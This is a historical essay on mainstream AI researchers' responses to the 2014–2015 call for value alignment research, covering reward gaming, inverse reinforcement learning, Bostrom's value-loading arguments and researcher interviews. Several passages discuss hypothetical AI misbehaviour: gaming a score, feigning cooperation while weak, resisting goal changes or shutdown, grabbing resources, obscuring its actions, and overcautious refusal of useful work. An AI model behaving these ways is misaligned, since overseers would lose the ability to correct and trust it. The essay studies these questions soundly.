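# How mainstream AI researchers received the call for value alignment research, 2014–2015

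## What researchers were being asked to work on

In 2014 and 2015, a small group of researchers asked the field of artificial intelligence (AI) to work on value alignment, the problem of making the goals a powerful AI system acts on match what people value. Few AI researchers had worked on it. Those asking included Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley; Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford; and two nonprofits, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the Future of Life Institute (FLI). Some established AI researchers signed an open letter supporting the research, some published objections to the fears behind it, and some did both, so signatures, objections and research projects have to count as separate kinds of evidence about what a person thought.

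The call for value alignment research combined a familiar engineering problem with a contested prediction about machines smarter than people. Even a robot vacuum cleaner can illustrate the engineering problem.

### A vacuum cleaner that games its score

Russell and Peter Norvig, a research director at Google, wrote the field's standard textbook. Its chapter *Intelligent Agents* (Russell and Norvig, 2010) describes a made-up world of two squares, each of which may be dirty, and a robot that can move left, move right or suck up dirt. A designer who wants a clean floor might score the robot by how much dirt it collects in an eight-hour shift. A robot that maximizes this score will clean up the dirt, dump it all on the floor and clean it up again, over and over until the shift ends.

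The textbook leaves out the arithmetic, so the figures here are invented. Each square starts with one unit of dirt, and the robot starts on A, runs for 1,000 steps and can empty its bin as an extra action. It can be scored by giving it either one point per unit of dirt collected or one point per clean square at the end of each step. One robot cleans A, moves to B, cleans B and stops. A second robot does the same, then spends the remaining steps dumping both units on B and collecting them again, which earns two points every two steps under the first scoring rule.

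| Behavior over 1,000 steps | Points for dirt collected | Points for clean squares |
|---|---|---|
| Cleans both squares, then stops | 2 | 1,998 |
| Cleans, then dumps and re-collects | 998 | 1,499 |

The first scoring rule makes the dumping robot look almost 500 times better than the honest one. The second puts the honest robot ahead.

Several terms that recur in the debate apply to this example. A utility function assigns each outcome a number, which the system tries to make as high as possible. When outcomes are uncertain, the system weights each number by the probability of that outcome and picks the action with the highest total. Reward is a score the machine receives as feedback while it works, such as a point for each unit of dirt. Reinforcement learning is the branch of AI in which machines learn by trial and error to collect as much reward as they can. Value specification means setting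 the machine's goal, either by writing it down or by having the machine learn it. Both robots in the table are competent, but the designer who counted dirt made a mistake in value specification.

*Intelligent Agents* recommends, as a rule of thumb, scoring a machine on what its designer wants in the environment, not on how the designer thinks it should behave. In the first edition of their textbook, *Artificial Intelligence*, Russell and Norvig (1995) had earlier warned that a clever agent scored on the dirt it collects might bring in a load each morning so that it has something to clean. They added that measuring how clean a floor is takes more trouble than weighing dirt, which tempts designers to score the dirt instead. Scoring cleanliness also leaves choices open. A robot that does a mediocre job all day and one that cleans furiously between long breaks can produce the same average cleanliness,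 and somebody has to decide which is preferable.

By 2014, students had been reading for almost twenty years that a machine can score well while behaving badly. The newer claim concerned far more capable machines with goals broader than cleaning a floor. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) imagined a programmer who wants a machine to promote human happiness. No programming language contains "happiness" as a basic term, and defining it through other human ideas, such as enjoyment, means those ideas must be defined too. The definition must eventually be written in terms of mathematical operations and the contents of memory. Bostrom judged it hopeless to write out any plausible human value this way. Using reward instead did not look like a solution either, since a sufficiently capable machine could get more reward by seizing control of the reward signal than by doing the work.

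### Learning a goal from what people do

If people cannot write their values down, a machine might infer them from their behavior. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from behavior, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and looks for the behavior that earns the most of it. Russell posed the problem in 1998. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) worked out which rewards are consistent with a given behavior and gave three algorithms for finding one.

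Suppose a machine has records of the routes a commuter chose and must work out how much she dislikes busy junctions. Let *w* be the minutes of delay she would accept to avoid one busy junction, and let a route's penalty be its travel time in minutes plus *w* times its number of busy junctions.

1. On Monday she takes a 30-minute route with no junctions over a 20-minute route with five. If she chose well by her own lights, 30 is no more than 20 + 5*w*, so *w* is at least 2.
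2. On Tuesday she takes a 20-minute route with two junctions over a 28-minute route with none. Then 20 + 2*w* is no more than 28, so *w* is at most 4.
3. The machine can now predict a choice it has no record of. A 25-minute route with one junction costs her between 27 and 29, so she should prefer it to a 35-minute route with none.
4. To drive her to work, the machine adopts the same costs as its own and searches for the cheapest route.

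Abbeel and Ng's *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004) used a weighted sum of known features as the reward for tasks such as driving. Drivers can show how they balance speed against safety far more easily than they can state the exact weights.

The method has two weaknesses, and researchers knew about both well before 2014. The first is that many different rewards fit the same behavior. *Learning from humans* (The Gradient, 2018) points out that a reward of zero everywhere fits any behavior, because it makes every behavior equally good. Ng and Russell dealt with this by preferring small, simple rewards that clearly separate the observed behavior from the next best option. Future of Life Institute (2017) illustrates the problem with a firefighter who runs into a burning building and saves a baby. A machine with only that observation could conclude that she values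 the child's life, that she was cold, or that she wanted the exercise. The hope is that many observations of many people would rule out the implausible explanations.

The other weakness is that the basic method assumes the person chooses well. If the commuter took Monday's route because she misread a sign, the bound on *w* is wrong, and more data will not correct it if she regularly misreads signs.

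In *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence*, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015) listed inverse reinforcement learning among the approaches worth pursuing. They were asking colleagues to extend existing work toward a new purpose. Neither the method nor its inventors came from a campaign about dangerous machines. Andrew Ng, who helped found this line of research, became one of the best-known skeptics of long-term AI risk in 2015.

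### Understanding and caring

The commuter example also shows the difference between understanding what a person wants and caring about it, which was central to much of the later argument. A machine that knows *w* can use it to plan the commuter's journey, but a toll company's machine could use the same number to find the highest price she would pay to skip a junction. Both machines understand her, in the sense that they can predict what she wants, but only the first cares, in the sense that it is motivated to bring about what she wants. Neither word implies that the machine has feelings.

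Bostrom applied this distinction to superintelligence, his term for a machine that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. If such a machine had the final goal "make us happy", meaning that it pursued people's happiness for its own sake, it might implant electrodes in the pleasure centers of their brains. Bostrom argued that the machine may well know that nobody meant this, but that its goal is to make people happy, not to do what the programmers had in mind when they wrote the goal. It would use what it knew about their intentions only as a means to its goal, for instance to predict when they would try to switch it off.

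Bostrom thought it would be hard to correct a machine's goal once the machine was clever enough to understand the correction. An early, weak system cannot represent an idea like human well-being, so nobody can make that its goal. By the time a system can represent the idea, it has reason to resist the change, because a machine with a different goal would do less to achieve the present one. Testing might not reveal bad goals, since a weak machine that had them would do best by cooperating until people could no longer stop it. Bostrom called the job of getting human values into a machine the value-loading problem, and wrote that it deserved "some of the next generation's best mathematical talent".

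He did not consider the problem insoluble. The approach he thought most promising resembles giving the machine a sealed envelope and instructing it to realize whatever values the letter inside describes. The machine starts out not knowing what the letter says, but has a reason to find out. Learning more would change its beliefs about the goal but not the goal itself, so its behavior would improve as its understanding did. The unsolved problem was how to build the instruction so that it refers to the right thing and keeps doing so as the machine revises its whole picture of the world. If the instruction were badly built, the machine might rewrite the letter to describe values that are easier to realize.

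Critics attacked this argument from opposite directions. *Superintelligence 12* (Grace, 2014), a set of notes for an online reading group on the book, quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker, who accepted that "being smart is not the same as wanting something". He drew the reassuring conclusion that an intelligent machine need not have the urge to dominate, which comes from the evolution of a particular primate. Most of Bostrom's case survives this objection because it does not depend on a lust for power. In his example, a machine built to make exactly one million paperclips can never be fully certain that it has made them, so it has a reason to keep counting and to acquire more computers to count with. Pinker's objection is stronger against the assumption that anyone would build a machine that pursues one goal so relentlessly.

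In an article for IEET, an institute concerned with technology and ethics, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel discussed a paper by the critic Richard Loosemore. Loosemore denied the gap between behavior and values, arguing that if people teach a machine certain values and it behaves accordingly in many situations, it probably has those values in general. He and Bostrom disagreed about how much good behavior proves. Loosemore treated it as ordinary evidence of good values, while Bostrom thought it lost its worth as evidence once a machine could plan around its examiners. No system in 2014 was capable enough to settle the matter by experiment, and both sides argued from assumptions about how future machines would work.

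### What the field had concluded in 2009

Russell recalled in *Human Compatible* (2019) that AI researchers had always aimed at human-level or superhuman machines while giving little or no thought to what would happen if they succeeded. One exception was a panel that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scholarly society, ran in 2008 and 2009. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, then the society's president, chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI lists 25 members, including Ng, Tom Dietterich, Tom Mitchell and Oren Etzioni. After months of discussion by email and telephone, 19 of them met at Asilomar in California in February 2009. That July, the chairs and six other members presented the panel's findings at IJCAI (2009), a major international AI conference.

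The best record of mainstream opinion before 2014 is *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009), the interim report by the panel's chairs. Horvitz and Selman reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, in which machines rapidly become more capable by improving their own design. The panelists were equally skeptical that people would lose control of intelligent systems on a large scale. One subgroup suggested telling the public how unlikely such outcomes were and focusing on nearer-term problems. Other members worked on those problems, which included privacy, criminal uses of AI, and legal liability when an autonomous system makes a costly mistake.

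Yet the panelists also shared a sense that more research would be valuable on understanding and verifying the full range of behavior of complex systems, so as to "minimize unexpected outcomes". Some wanted technical work to define an intelligence explosion more carefully and estimate how likely one was. Either side could therefore quote the panel in 2015, and Russell, Dewey and Tegmark quoted it in support of new research. The panel's summary is weak evidence of what individual members believed, because two chairs summarized the discussion without taking a vote or attaching names to views.

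The panel met at Asilomar, where biologists had discussed the risks of recombinant DNA in 1975, but it saw little urgency. Horvitz and Selman stressed that the biologists had faced sudden advances and a moratorium on experiments, whereas AI researchers openly called their own field's progress somewhat disappointing. In *Intelligence Explosion*, his slides for an FLI conference in January 2015, Selman, a co-chair of the panel, recalled that the warnings of 2009 had come from outside AI and had seemed alarmist. His impression was that a good fraction of researchers had since changed their minds, mainly because machines were finally beginning to see and hear, but he added that researchers still had no consensus about what to do.

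Those asking for alignment research also argued that a distant danger could not wait. Russell compared the situation to receiving a radio signal from an advanced alien civilization announcing that it would arrive in sixty years, and Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015) repeats the comparison. He thought nobody would ignore such a signal just because the arrival was decades away. The comparison works only for someone who already expects superhuman AI to arrive, and the panel's skeptics did not.

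### The people under pressure to answer

"Mainstream" here means people with standing in the field, those who led its societies and laboratories or wrote its textbooks. Horvitz and Dietterich had both served as president of AAAI. Russell and Norvig had written a textbook that a generation of students learned from. Etzioni ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, and Ng was chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu. Russell was the most prominent member of this group to ask for alignment research, so the dispute was not simply between insiders and outsiders. Horvitz, Dietterich, Etzioni and Ng had all sat on the 2009 panel, so they had already encountered the question.

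The warnings that reached the newspapers came from outside AI research. In October 2014 Elon Musk, the head of the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, called AI probably humanity's biggest existential threat. In December the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence could end the human race. Both men sat on FLI's scientific advisory board. Because they were famous, journalists began putting what had been a specialist question to anyone who worked on AI. Etzioni felt that one-sided coverage of the risks was maligning the field. Researchers who spoke up over the following months were often responding both to headlines about killer machines and to a proposal for technical research, and those who dismissed the headlines did not always reject the proposal.

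The main events ran in this order:

- Early 2014: three senior researchers give interviews on long-term AI risk.
- Summer 2014: Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*.
- November and December 2014: the roboticist Rodney Brooks and Etzioni publish replies to the warnings.
- Early 2015: the computer scientist Ernest Davis publishes a critical review of Bostrom's book.
- January 2015: FLI holds its conference in Puerto Rico and releases the open letter; AAAI hosts a workshop on AI and ethics.
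- March 2015: Ng compares fear of hostile AI to worry about overpopulation on Mars.
- July 2015: FLI announces its first research grants.
- October 2015: Dietterich and Horvitz set out their own priorities in a computing magazine.
- 2016: a survey asks authors from the 2015 machine learning conferences for their views.

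## Three senior researchers interviewed in early 2014

Between February and April 2014, three senior AI researchers discussed long-term risk with GiveWell, a nonprofit that advises donors on where their money will do the most good. GiveWell was deciding whether the subject deserved funding. Its notes record what the three thought before *Superintelligence* was published and the public argument began. All three later signed the open letter, *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence*.

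GiveWell's notes summarize each researcher's main points and are not transcripts, so any phrase in them may be the note-taker's. The three researchers are also not a representative sample of the field. Tom Mitchell and Tom Dietterich had both sat on the 2009 panel, and Mitchell suggested that GiveWell talk to Dietterich. Stuart Russell was already advising a Cambridge center that studies threats to human survival. The notes are good evidence of the reasons these three people gave, but we can learn almost nothing from them about how many of their colleagues shared those reasons.

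### Tom Mitchell: viruses and privacy matter more

Tom Mitchell chaired the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. In GiveWell's *A conversation with Tom Mitchell on February 19, 2014* (2014), the interviewers asked him about the threat from extremely intelligent machines, citing Russell and Norvig's textbook discussion of it. Mitchell thought such machines were probably not a significant concern for the next 20 to 40 years.

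He ranked two present problems above it. One was computer viruses, which could do far more harm now that people carried phones full of sensors and passwords. A virus might impersonate someone by email and then block the calls that would have alerted the victim. The other was society's clumsy handling of private data. Phone location records could show whom a patient with a contagious disease had recently been near, but most people treated data as either private or not and overlooked useful compromises.

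Mitchell also argued that criminals profit from better viruses, so somebody will write them, whereas researchers have little to gain from building an AI that threatens society. This is a sensible reply to the fear that someone will build a dangerous machine on purpose. It is a weaker reply to the concern about mistakes in value specification, because designers make those without any incentive, as with the vacuum cleaner that dumped its dirt back on the floor.

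Mitchell did describe how an accident could happen in the very long run, using his own research as the example. His program, the Never-Ending Language Learner, read web pages around the clock to learn facts and word meanings. It read the web without acting on it, but researchers were interested in making such systems more active, perhaps by letting them host web pages or send emails. In 2014 researchers could mostly understand what these systems learned and why they made their decisions, but a more sophisticated system might be harder to understand. If it were also "for some reason motivated" to obscure what it was doing, it might behave in harmful ways that nobody had anticipated.

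The weak point in Mitchell's story is that it doesn't explain the motive. Bostrom supplied one a few months later, when he argued that a machine with bad goals would cooperate while it was weak. Mitchell's scenario is therefore close to Bostrom's, although Mitchell thought it remote. He concluded that it made sense to think "at least a little bit" about such questions, and that AI researchers should have a better idea of how to respond if a problem arose.

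### Stuart Russell: why the field had not looked

Nine days later GiveWell spoke to Russell. He expected the effects of powerful AI to be positive on balance but thought the range of possible outcomes was very wide. In the late 1990s he had tried to interest colleagues in the subject by running a workshop called "The Big Picture", but got the impression that most people in the field did not want to focus on the long-term effects of major advances.

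GiveWell's *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014) reports Russell's view that the subject did not seem serious to AI researchers because it had long belonged to science fiction and to a fringe of their community that usually lacked strong technical credentials. He thought researchers were also defensive, because they had invested their careers in the benefits of AI and sometimes took talk of risk as a technophobic attack on the field. Russell believed they had misjudged their own interests, since society would tolerate advanced AI, like nuclear power, only if it seemed safe, and reckless deployment would forfeit the benefits.

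Two more barriers were practical. Most experts worked on problems relevant to the near future, and studying abstract long-term risks would take time away from that work. The field was large and fragmented, with no single international body to set ethical guidelines or good practice for designing highly intelligent systems.

Russell put most weight on a fifth barrier, the lack of a technical framework, meaning an agreed way of stating the problem precisely enough for researchers to work on it. Unlike embarrassment or defensiveness, which persuasion might overcome, this barrier also stops researchers who are already persuaded, because they cannot write a paper without a well-defined problem.

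He could at least describe the difficulty. One way to give a machine a goal is to write a utility function. Bostrom illustrates the danger with a story about a factory AI whose final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It converts the Earth into paperclips and then starts on the rest of the universe. As a simpler example, suppose a machine must divide 100 tons of steel between paperclips and bridge repairs, and its utility function counts only paperclips. Its utility is highest when all 100 tons go into paperclips, however little the last ton adds. Russell later described the general problem in a comment on the website Edge, which GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) quotes. When a system optimizes a function of *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* of them, it will often push the others to extreme values. If people care about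 one of those other variables, they may find the result highly undesirable.

The alternative is to teach the machine by rewarding good behavior instead of writing a function for it. Russell replied that somebody must still define the condition that triggers the reward. In the steel example, a rule that gives a reward whenever a sensor counts a paperclip leaves out the bridges, as the written function did. He therefore thought the paperclip argument applied to both methods.

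Child-rearing was the only available model for preparing an intelligent system to behave reasonably among people, but it is far from perfect and might not work for machines at all. GiveWell's notes do not mention inverse reinforcement learning, although Russell had posed that problem himself. The notes are summaries, so he may have brought it up in the conversation.

Russell also considered a superintelligent theorem-prover, which would only judge whether statements are valid, whereas an agent makes decisions. It would carry fewer risks than an agent, and most of them would be limited by how far people were willing to act on its answers. Governments might restrict access to it much as they restrict nuclear technology. In theory, it could determine whether the design of a superintelligent agent was safe. But that would require a formal statement of what a safe design must do, and experts disagreed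 about whether anyone could write one.

### Tom Dietterich: full disks and Asimov's laws

Dietterich, a professor at Oregon State University, was the most direct about runaway self-improvement, a chain reaction in which AI improves ever faster. According to GiveWell's *A conversation with Tom Dietterich on April 28th, 2014* (2014), he did not rule it out but saw no evidence that it was likely, and he noted that many people writing about AI assumed it would happen.

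Dietterich drew his evidence from systems he had worked on. In the 2000s the US military's research agency, DARPA, funded CALO, an office assistant that learned from experience. It could run for only about a week before it filled its disks. Several of its researchers went on to develop Apple's Siri, which also posed no danger of runaway improvement. Dietterich argued that limits of this kind would stop learning systems from growing exponentially more capable. A system that runs indefinitely has to forget things selectively, and very few people were studying how to do this.

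CALO is good evidence about the systems of its time but weaker evidence about an intelligence explosion, because a system that fills a disk with experience is not redesigning itself. Engineers can also buy larger disks, and the shortage of research on forgetting does not show that the problem is insoluble, since few people had tried to solve it. The case for value alignment does not depend on an explosion either, because a machine that became very capable through decades of ordinary engineering could still pursue a badly specified goal.

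On the question of goals, Dietterich said that research by Oren Etzioni and Dan Weld had shown how hard it would be to implement laws like the three that Isaac Asimov imagined for robots in his science fiction. The first of Asimov's laws forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to allow one to come to harm. Such laws are hard to implement, Dietterich said, because the machine must decide whether a law applies to a particular action, including one that leads to an injury only indirectly.

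Twenty years earlier, Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, had described a software agent that receives an order to bring disk use below 90 percent and obeys by deleting irreplaceable files. Their remedy was a type of constraint called "dont-disturb", which lists conditions the agent must never violate. One example requires that every file either still exists or has a copy on tape. It works as follows:

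1. The agent considers deleting a file called paper.tex to free some space.
2. Before adding this step to its plan, it checks the effects of the deletion against every constraint. It finds a conflict if paper.tex has no copy on tape.
3. It can then plan to copy the file to tape first, or reject the deletion and look for another way to free space.
4. If nothing else works, it refuses the order, because the constraint outranks the command.

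This is a partial solution to a value specification problem, and Etzioni, who helped devise it, became a prominent critic of the 2014 warnings. The agent doesn't have to judge what counts as harm because people list the forbidden conditions in advance. The method also requires the agent to know the complete state of the world, predict every effect of its actions and be the only source of change. Weld and Etzioni did not claim to have solved the second half of Asimov's law, the duty to prevent harm. An agent with that duty might turn down useful work and spend all its time looking for dangers.

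Dietterich's own research included what he called competence modeling, which gives a machine a model of what it can and cannot do. He was also interested in machines that act alone on easy decisions and consult a person on hard ones. The main challenge is getting the machine to recognize which decisions are hard. In the short term, he worried about criminals using malware that imitates a bank's customers, or bots that spread false stories to move share prices. He and Horvitz developed this emphasis on nearer risks in their 2015 article.

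### Where the three disagreed

Only Mitchell gave a date. Dietterich objected to the mechanism, and the notes record no forecast from Russell, who wanted work to start at once. Russell argued that the case for waiting was weaker than it had been five or ten years earlier, because many areas of AI were advancing quickly and a small improvement in an algorithm could be worth billions of dollars. Dietterich saw less commercial pressure toward a machine with general human abilities, since there was less to gain from automating what people already do well. Both claims can be true, since companies might pay heavily for better speech recognition or image search without wanting a general-purpose mind. The open question would then be whether enough of those separate improvements would together produce one.

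All three mentioned the 2009 panel. Mitchell named it as an exception to the general lack of discussion. Dietterich, who had attended, found it interesting but said it produced few concrete results. Russell, who had not been a member, said it had mainly concluded that the technology was too distant to be a present concern. His summary is harsher than the panel's own report justifies, since Horvitz and Selman also reported support for further research.

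Russell treated the danger as a technical problem that lacked a technical formulation. Dietterich doubted that AI researchers alone were the right people to assess it, just as the developers of jet propulsion might have been poorly placed to say whether it would power record-breaking cars or bombers. He wanted lawyers, philosophers and economists involved. Mitchell wanted something like preparedness from researchers and proposed no line of research on advanced AI.

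In practical terms, the researchers differed most over how the subject could become respectable. Russell suggested bringing about a dozen researchers together for one or two weeks to create a framework. They would need a few years to publish it and get some useful technical results, after which DARPA or the National Science Foundation (NSF) might fund a full program. He thought earlier government funding was possible but unlikely.

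Dietterich would have started with funding. He said the AI community already accepted safety research such as Weld and Etzioni's as legitimate, but funding agencies preferred to pay for greater capability. He thought grants would probably attract academics, and that a foundation could support interdisciplinary meetings organized by AAAI. He too hoped to interest the NSF eventually. FLI's 2015 grants took roughly this approach. Dietterich said its main weakness was that funders might find it hard to judge the proposals. A framework of the kind Russell wanted would have given them criteria for doing so.

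Dietterich's and Russell's different views of the subject's standing are easier to reconcile, because they were describing different research. Dietterich was talking about limiting the autonomous systems of the day, and Russell about machines far more capable than people. A researcher could work on the first problem without embarrassment and still avoid the second.

### GiveWell's explanation for the silence

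The interviews informed the work of the Open Philanthropy Project, a part of GiveWell that looked for neglected causes and later became a separate organization. In June 2014, Alexander Berger, who had taken part in all three conversations, wrote in *Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas* (Berger 2014) that most academic AI researchers seemed not to regard the rapid development of powerful autonomous agents as a substantial risk, though they did think it worth preparing for accidents in crucial systems and AI-enabled crime. He would normally have deferred to that majority, but he had seen no rigorous public assessment by credible AI researchers to support their lack of concern. He thought paying for one could be valuable even if it proved them right.

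Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, added a note to the post asking whether the inactivity reflected "justified confidence that action is not needed now" or a failure to act when action might help. He guessed the second, which was a reversal for him. In *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, published by Open Philanthropy in 2016, he explains that he had known MIRI's arguments since 2007 and had taken the lack of expert support as a sign that experts had strong counterarguments they were not bothering to state. By 2012 he thought the main one was that MIRI assumed future AI would consist of agents that act on their own, when engineers might instead build tools that give information and leave the acting to people.

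After moving to San Francisco in 2013, Karnofsky met more people who worked in AI. He gathered from them that most of their colleagues were uninterested in AI risk or reluctant to discuss it for fear of seeming unserious, but did not necessarily have concrete reasons to dismiss it. He expected those colleagues to ignore or attack *Superintelligence*, and its favorable reception surprised him. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), Karnofsky concluded that no academic field could count as "the locus of relevant expertise", because the risks mixed technical and social questions, did not match any recognizable near-term problem, and did not belong naturally to any branch of computer science.

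Karnofsky's conclusion matches Russell's complaint about the missing framework and Dietterich's doubts about whether AI researchers could assess the danger alone. But Karnofsky's organization had interviewed both men, so the agreement is not independent confirmation. Much of his other evidence was secondhand, and by 2016 he had become an advocate for the cause. However, his June 2014 note shows that he had formed the view before the book appeared.

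The interviews only partly support him. Mitchell and Dietterich both gave brief but concrete reasons for thinking the danger remote, but neither argued that research would be a waste of effort. GiveWell's 2015 review, which separates these two positions, reports a fairly extensive search for sophisticated arguments that the risks were not worth preparing for, and calls the ones it found "largely unconvincing". However, the failure to find a good rebuttal is weak evidence that none existed. A researcher who expects a danger to be forty years away has little reason to spend a month refuting it, which is Russell's point about opportunity cost applied to the skeptics.

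GiveWell never finished asking researchers for their views. Its *Open Philanthropy Project update* (2015) explains that GiveWell had hoped to learn what mainstream computer scientists thought of the arguments in Bostrom's book, but paused the investigation when it learned that FLI was planning a conference on the same subject.

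## Rodney Brooks and Oren Etzioni: AI as a tool without a will

GiveWell found few detailed public arguments against preparing for advanced AI, but Rodney Brooks and Oren Etzioni published short ones in November and December 2014. Brooks had directed MIT's computer science and AI laboratory and co-founded iRobot, which made the Roomba vacuum cleaner. He now ran Rethink Robotics, which built factory robots. Both men argued that AI is a tool with no will of its own, which seems to leave nothing to align.

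The tool argument combines three claims: current systems do not want anything, progress on narrow tasks such as labeling photographs is not progress toward general intelligence, and a machine acts on its own only if someone designs it to. Brooks argued mainly for the first two, and Etzioni for the third. Any one of them could be true while the others are false, so a reply to one may not answer the others.

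### Brooks on robots that want nothing

Brooks wrote *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (Robohub, 2014) in response to press articles in which well-known people from outside AI speculated about malevolent machines. He told readers to relax, because he thought it a mistake to worry about malevolent AI at any time in the next few hundred years. He argued that a machine would need intentions and an understanding of human goals and motives to mean people harm. Deep learning, the technique behind the recent advances, trains a large network of simple units on many examples. It could enable a machine to recognize whether a picture contained a cat, but it did not give the machine goals, help it explain how it reached its answer, or help it work out what would follow if the answer were wrong.

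Brooks drew his evidence from robots he had helped to build. He thought the Roomba perhaps had more volition than any other robot, since it comes out on schedule, finds its way around rearranged furniture and avoids falling down stairs. When it detects the sound of dirt in its suction system, it circles the spot until the noise drops below a set level. But it treats a person as just another obstacle, and its software does not connect the dirt with the people who live in the house. Rethink's factory robot, Baxter, stops when it bumps into someone, but it cannot connect the person in its path with the person who trained it.

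Brooks offered the Roomba as a reason to relax, but it also illustrates the worry behind the call for value alignment research. A Roomba cannot resent its owners or care about them, and only follows a signal that its designers chose. It is harmless because it is weak and stops when the noise dies down. The textbook's vacuum cleaner had no more will than a Roomba, but it still did the wrong thing, dumping its dirt in order to collect it again.

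### Labeling cats and understanding the world

Brooks thought the public had mistaken real advances in one part of AI for progress toward a mind. He did not expect Moore's law, the steady growth in computing power, to help build one. He gave the example of winged aircraft, which people had flown for over a century before engineers made one land on a branch as birds do. Faster computers had helped with the tools, but the breakthrough came from working out the mathematics of a stalling wing.

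Common sense had proved harder still. Doug Lenat's Cyc project had spent twenty years writing down millions of logical sentences about how the world works. Brooks called it a heroic effort that had not given any AI system even a simple understanding of the world. Nobody was seriously trying to connect knowledge like that of IBM's question-answering system Watson to a Roomba or Baxter robot, because the difficulties were enormous and the benefits unknown. A malevolent AI would need an understanding of the world, tools that could outmaneuver human hands, and enough insight into people to outwit them. Brooks guessed that all this would most likely take centuries.

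He returned to the point a few weeks later in *Mistaking Performance For Competence* (Brooks, 2015), warning that words like "think" and "intelligence" each have many meanings. MIRI's *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI* quotes his example of a program that correctly labels a photograph as a baby with a stuffed toy. A person who could do that could also answer many other questions about babies and toys, so people tend to assume the program can too. Brooks admitted that the program did much better than AI practitioners had expected for 2014. This weakens his forecast a little, since it shows that the speed of progress could surprise experts even on narrow tasks.

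### Etzioni on intelligence and autonomy

Etzioni published his article in December in response to the warnings from Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking. The University of Washington's *It's Time to Intelligently Discuss Artificial Intelligence* (2014) reproduces its main passages. Etzioni wrote that the popular dystopian picture of AI is wrong for one reason: "it equates intelligence with autonomy". He thought an AI system was as unlikely to start doing what it wants for its own purposes as a calculator was to start making its own calculations. He attributed the confusion to people's fear of becoming irrelevant.

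Etzioni explained his view more fully in a 2017 lecture at the Stevens Institute of Technology. He said people expect intelligence and autonomy to go together because humans, the intelligent beings they know best, have both. AlphaGo, which had beaten champions at the board game Go, had only a narrow kind of intelligence, he argued. It could not explain its play and did not know that it had won. Etzioni called it a fancy calculator that analyzes possible moves instead of multiplying. His distinction implies that engineers can choose whether to give a capable system autonomy.

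In 2014, AI programs could not read elementary school textbooks or pass a fourth-grade science test. Etzioni also worried that restricting AI research out of unjustified fear could lead to deaths by delaying useful inventions. Those asking for alignment research had not proposed such restrictions, and Etzioni signed their open letter the following month.

His calculator comparison is persuasive because a calculator does one sum and stops, but other software is less passive. In an online discussion of the article, *AI will empower us, not exterminate us* (SeekingEternity), one reader replied that much depends on how a system separates planning from acting and on where its feedback loops are. A program that only proposes a plan leaves the decision to a person. If engineers add a loop that carries out the plan, checks the result and plans again, the same program becomes an agent.

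### The conversation on Edge

Between Brooks's essay and Etzioni's article, the website Edge published a long talk by the computer scientist Jaron Lanier and invited comments. Eighteen people responded, most of whom worked outside AI. They included Brooks, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell.

Lanier (2014), in *The Myth Of AI*, went further than Brooks and described AI as a mythology attached to a useful set of techniques. Automatic translation, for instance, looks like the work of a freestanding intelligence, but it depends on fresh examples from millions of human translators, who receive no payment for them. He also imagined cheap drones that fly around killing people, and argued that it makes little difference whether teenagers, terrorists or an AI program directs them. In his view, the harm comes from the actuator, the part of a system that acts on the physical world, so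 society should control the drones and stop worrying about the program.

Lanier is right that control over actuators limits the harm any program can do. But his thought experiment assumes that every controller would do exactly the same thing with the drones, so it leaves out the advantage a more intelligent controller would have. MIRI's *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (2014) compared his view to saying that humans rule the planet because of their actuators, not their intelligence.

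MIRI mainly complained that several contributors were answering arguments it and Bostrom had not made. The physicist Lee Smolin thought the worry rested on Moore's law. MIRI denied this and replied that both it and Bostrom expected human-level AI later than the field's most-cited researchers did. The writer Kevin Kelly could not see what an AI would gain by preventing outsiders from altering it. MIRI answered with Bostrom's point that a machine will do less to achieve its present goal if people change that goal. This applies to almost any goal, even calculating digits of pi, and does not require the machine to be selfish.

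### Russell's reply: good decisions, wrong objective

Russell's comment, which came after most of the others, began with nuclear physics. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading authority on atoms, dismissed the idea of getting power from them as moonshine. The next day Leo Szilard thought of the neutron chain reaction. Naming Brooks, Russell argued that the gap between an expert's "impossible" and the discovery that proves it wrong can be hours rather than centuries. However, Szilard had only an idea at first, and he did not demonstrate the key reaction in uranium until 1939. A single case also cannot show how often confident experts are wrong. Russell himself said the story proved nothing about AI. He thought taking the subject seriously required only a convincing argument that the possibility of disaster was more than infinitesimal, not proof that it would happen.

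He agreed with the skeptics that many arguments for AI risk were unconvincing, especially those based on Moore's law or on machines that spontaneously become conscious and evil. MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015) quotes the core of the argument he put in their place. The main concern is "not spooky emergent consciousness" but the ability to make high-quality decisions. Quality here means how well an action's likely outcomes score under a utility function that a human designer presumably wrote. Russell saw two problems with this:

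1. The utility function may not match human values, which are very hard to pin down.
2. Any sufficiently capable system will prefer to keep itself in existence and to acquire physical and computing resources, because these help it to succeed at its task.

A system can therefore be dangerous without any purpose of its own. Russell added that a highly capable decision maker connected through the internet to billions of screens and much of the world's infrastructure could affect humanity irreversibly. Mainstream AI research aimed to make better decisions under whatever utility function the designer supplied, and the field was spending billions of dollars a year on that goal.

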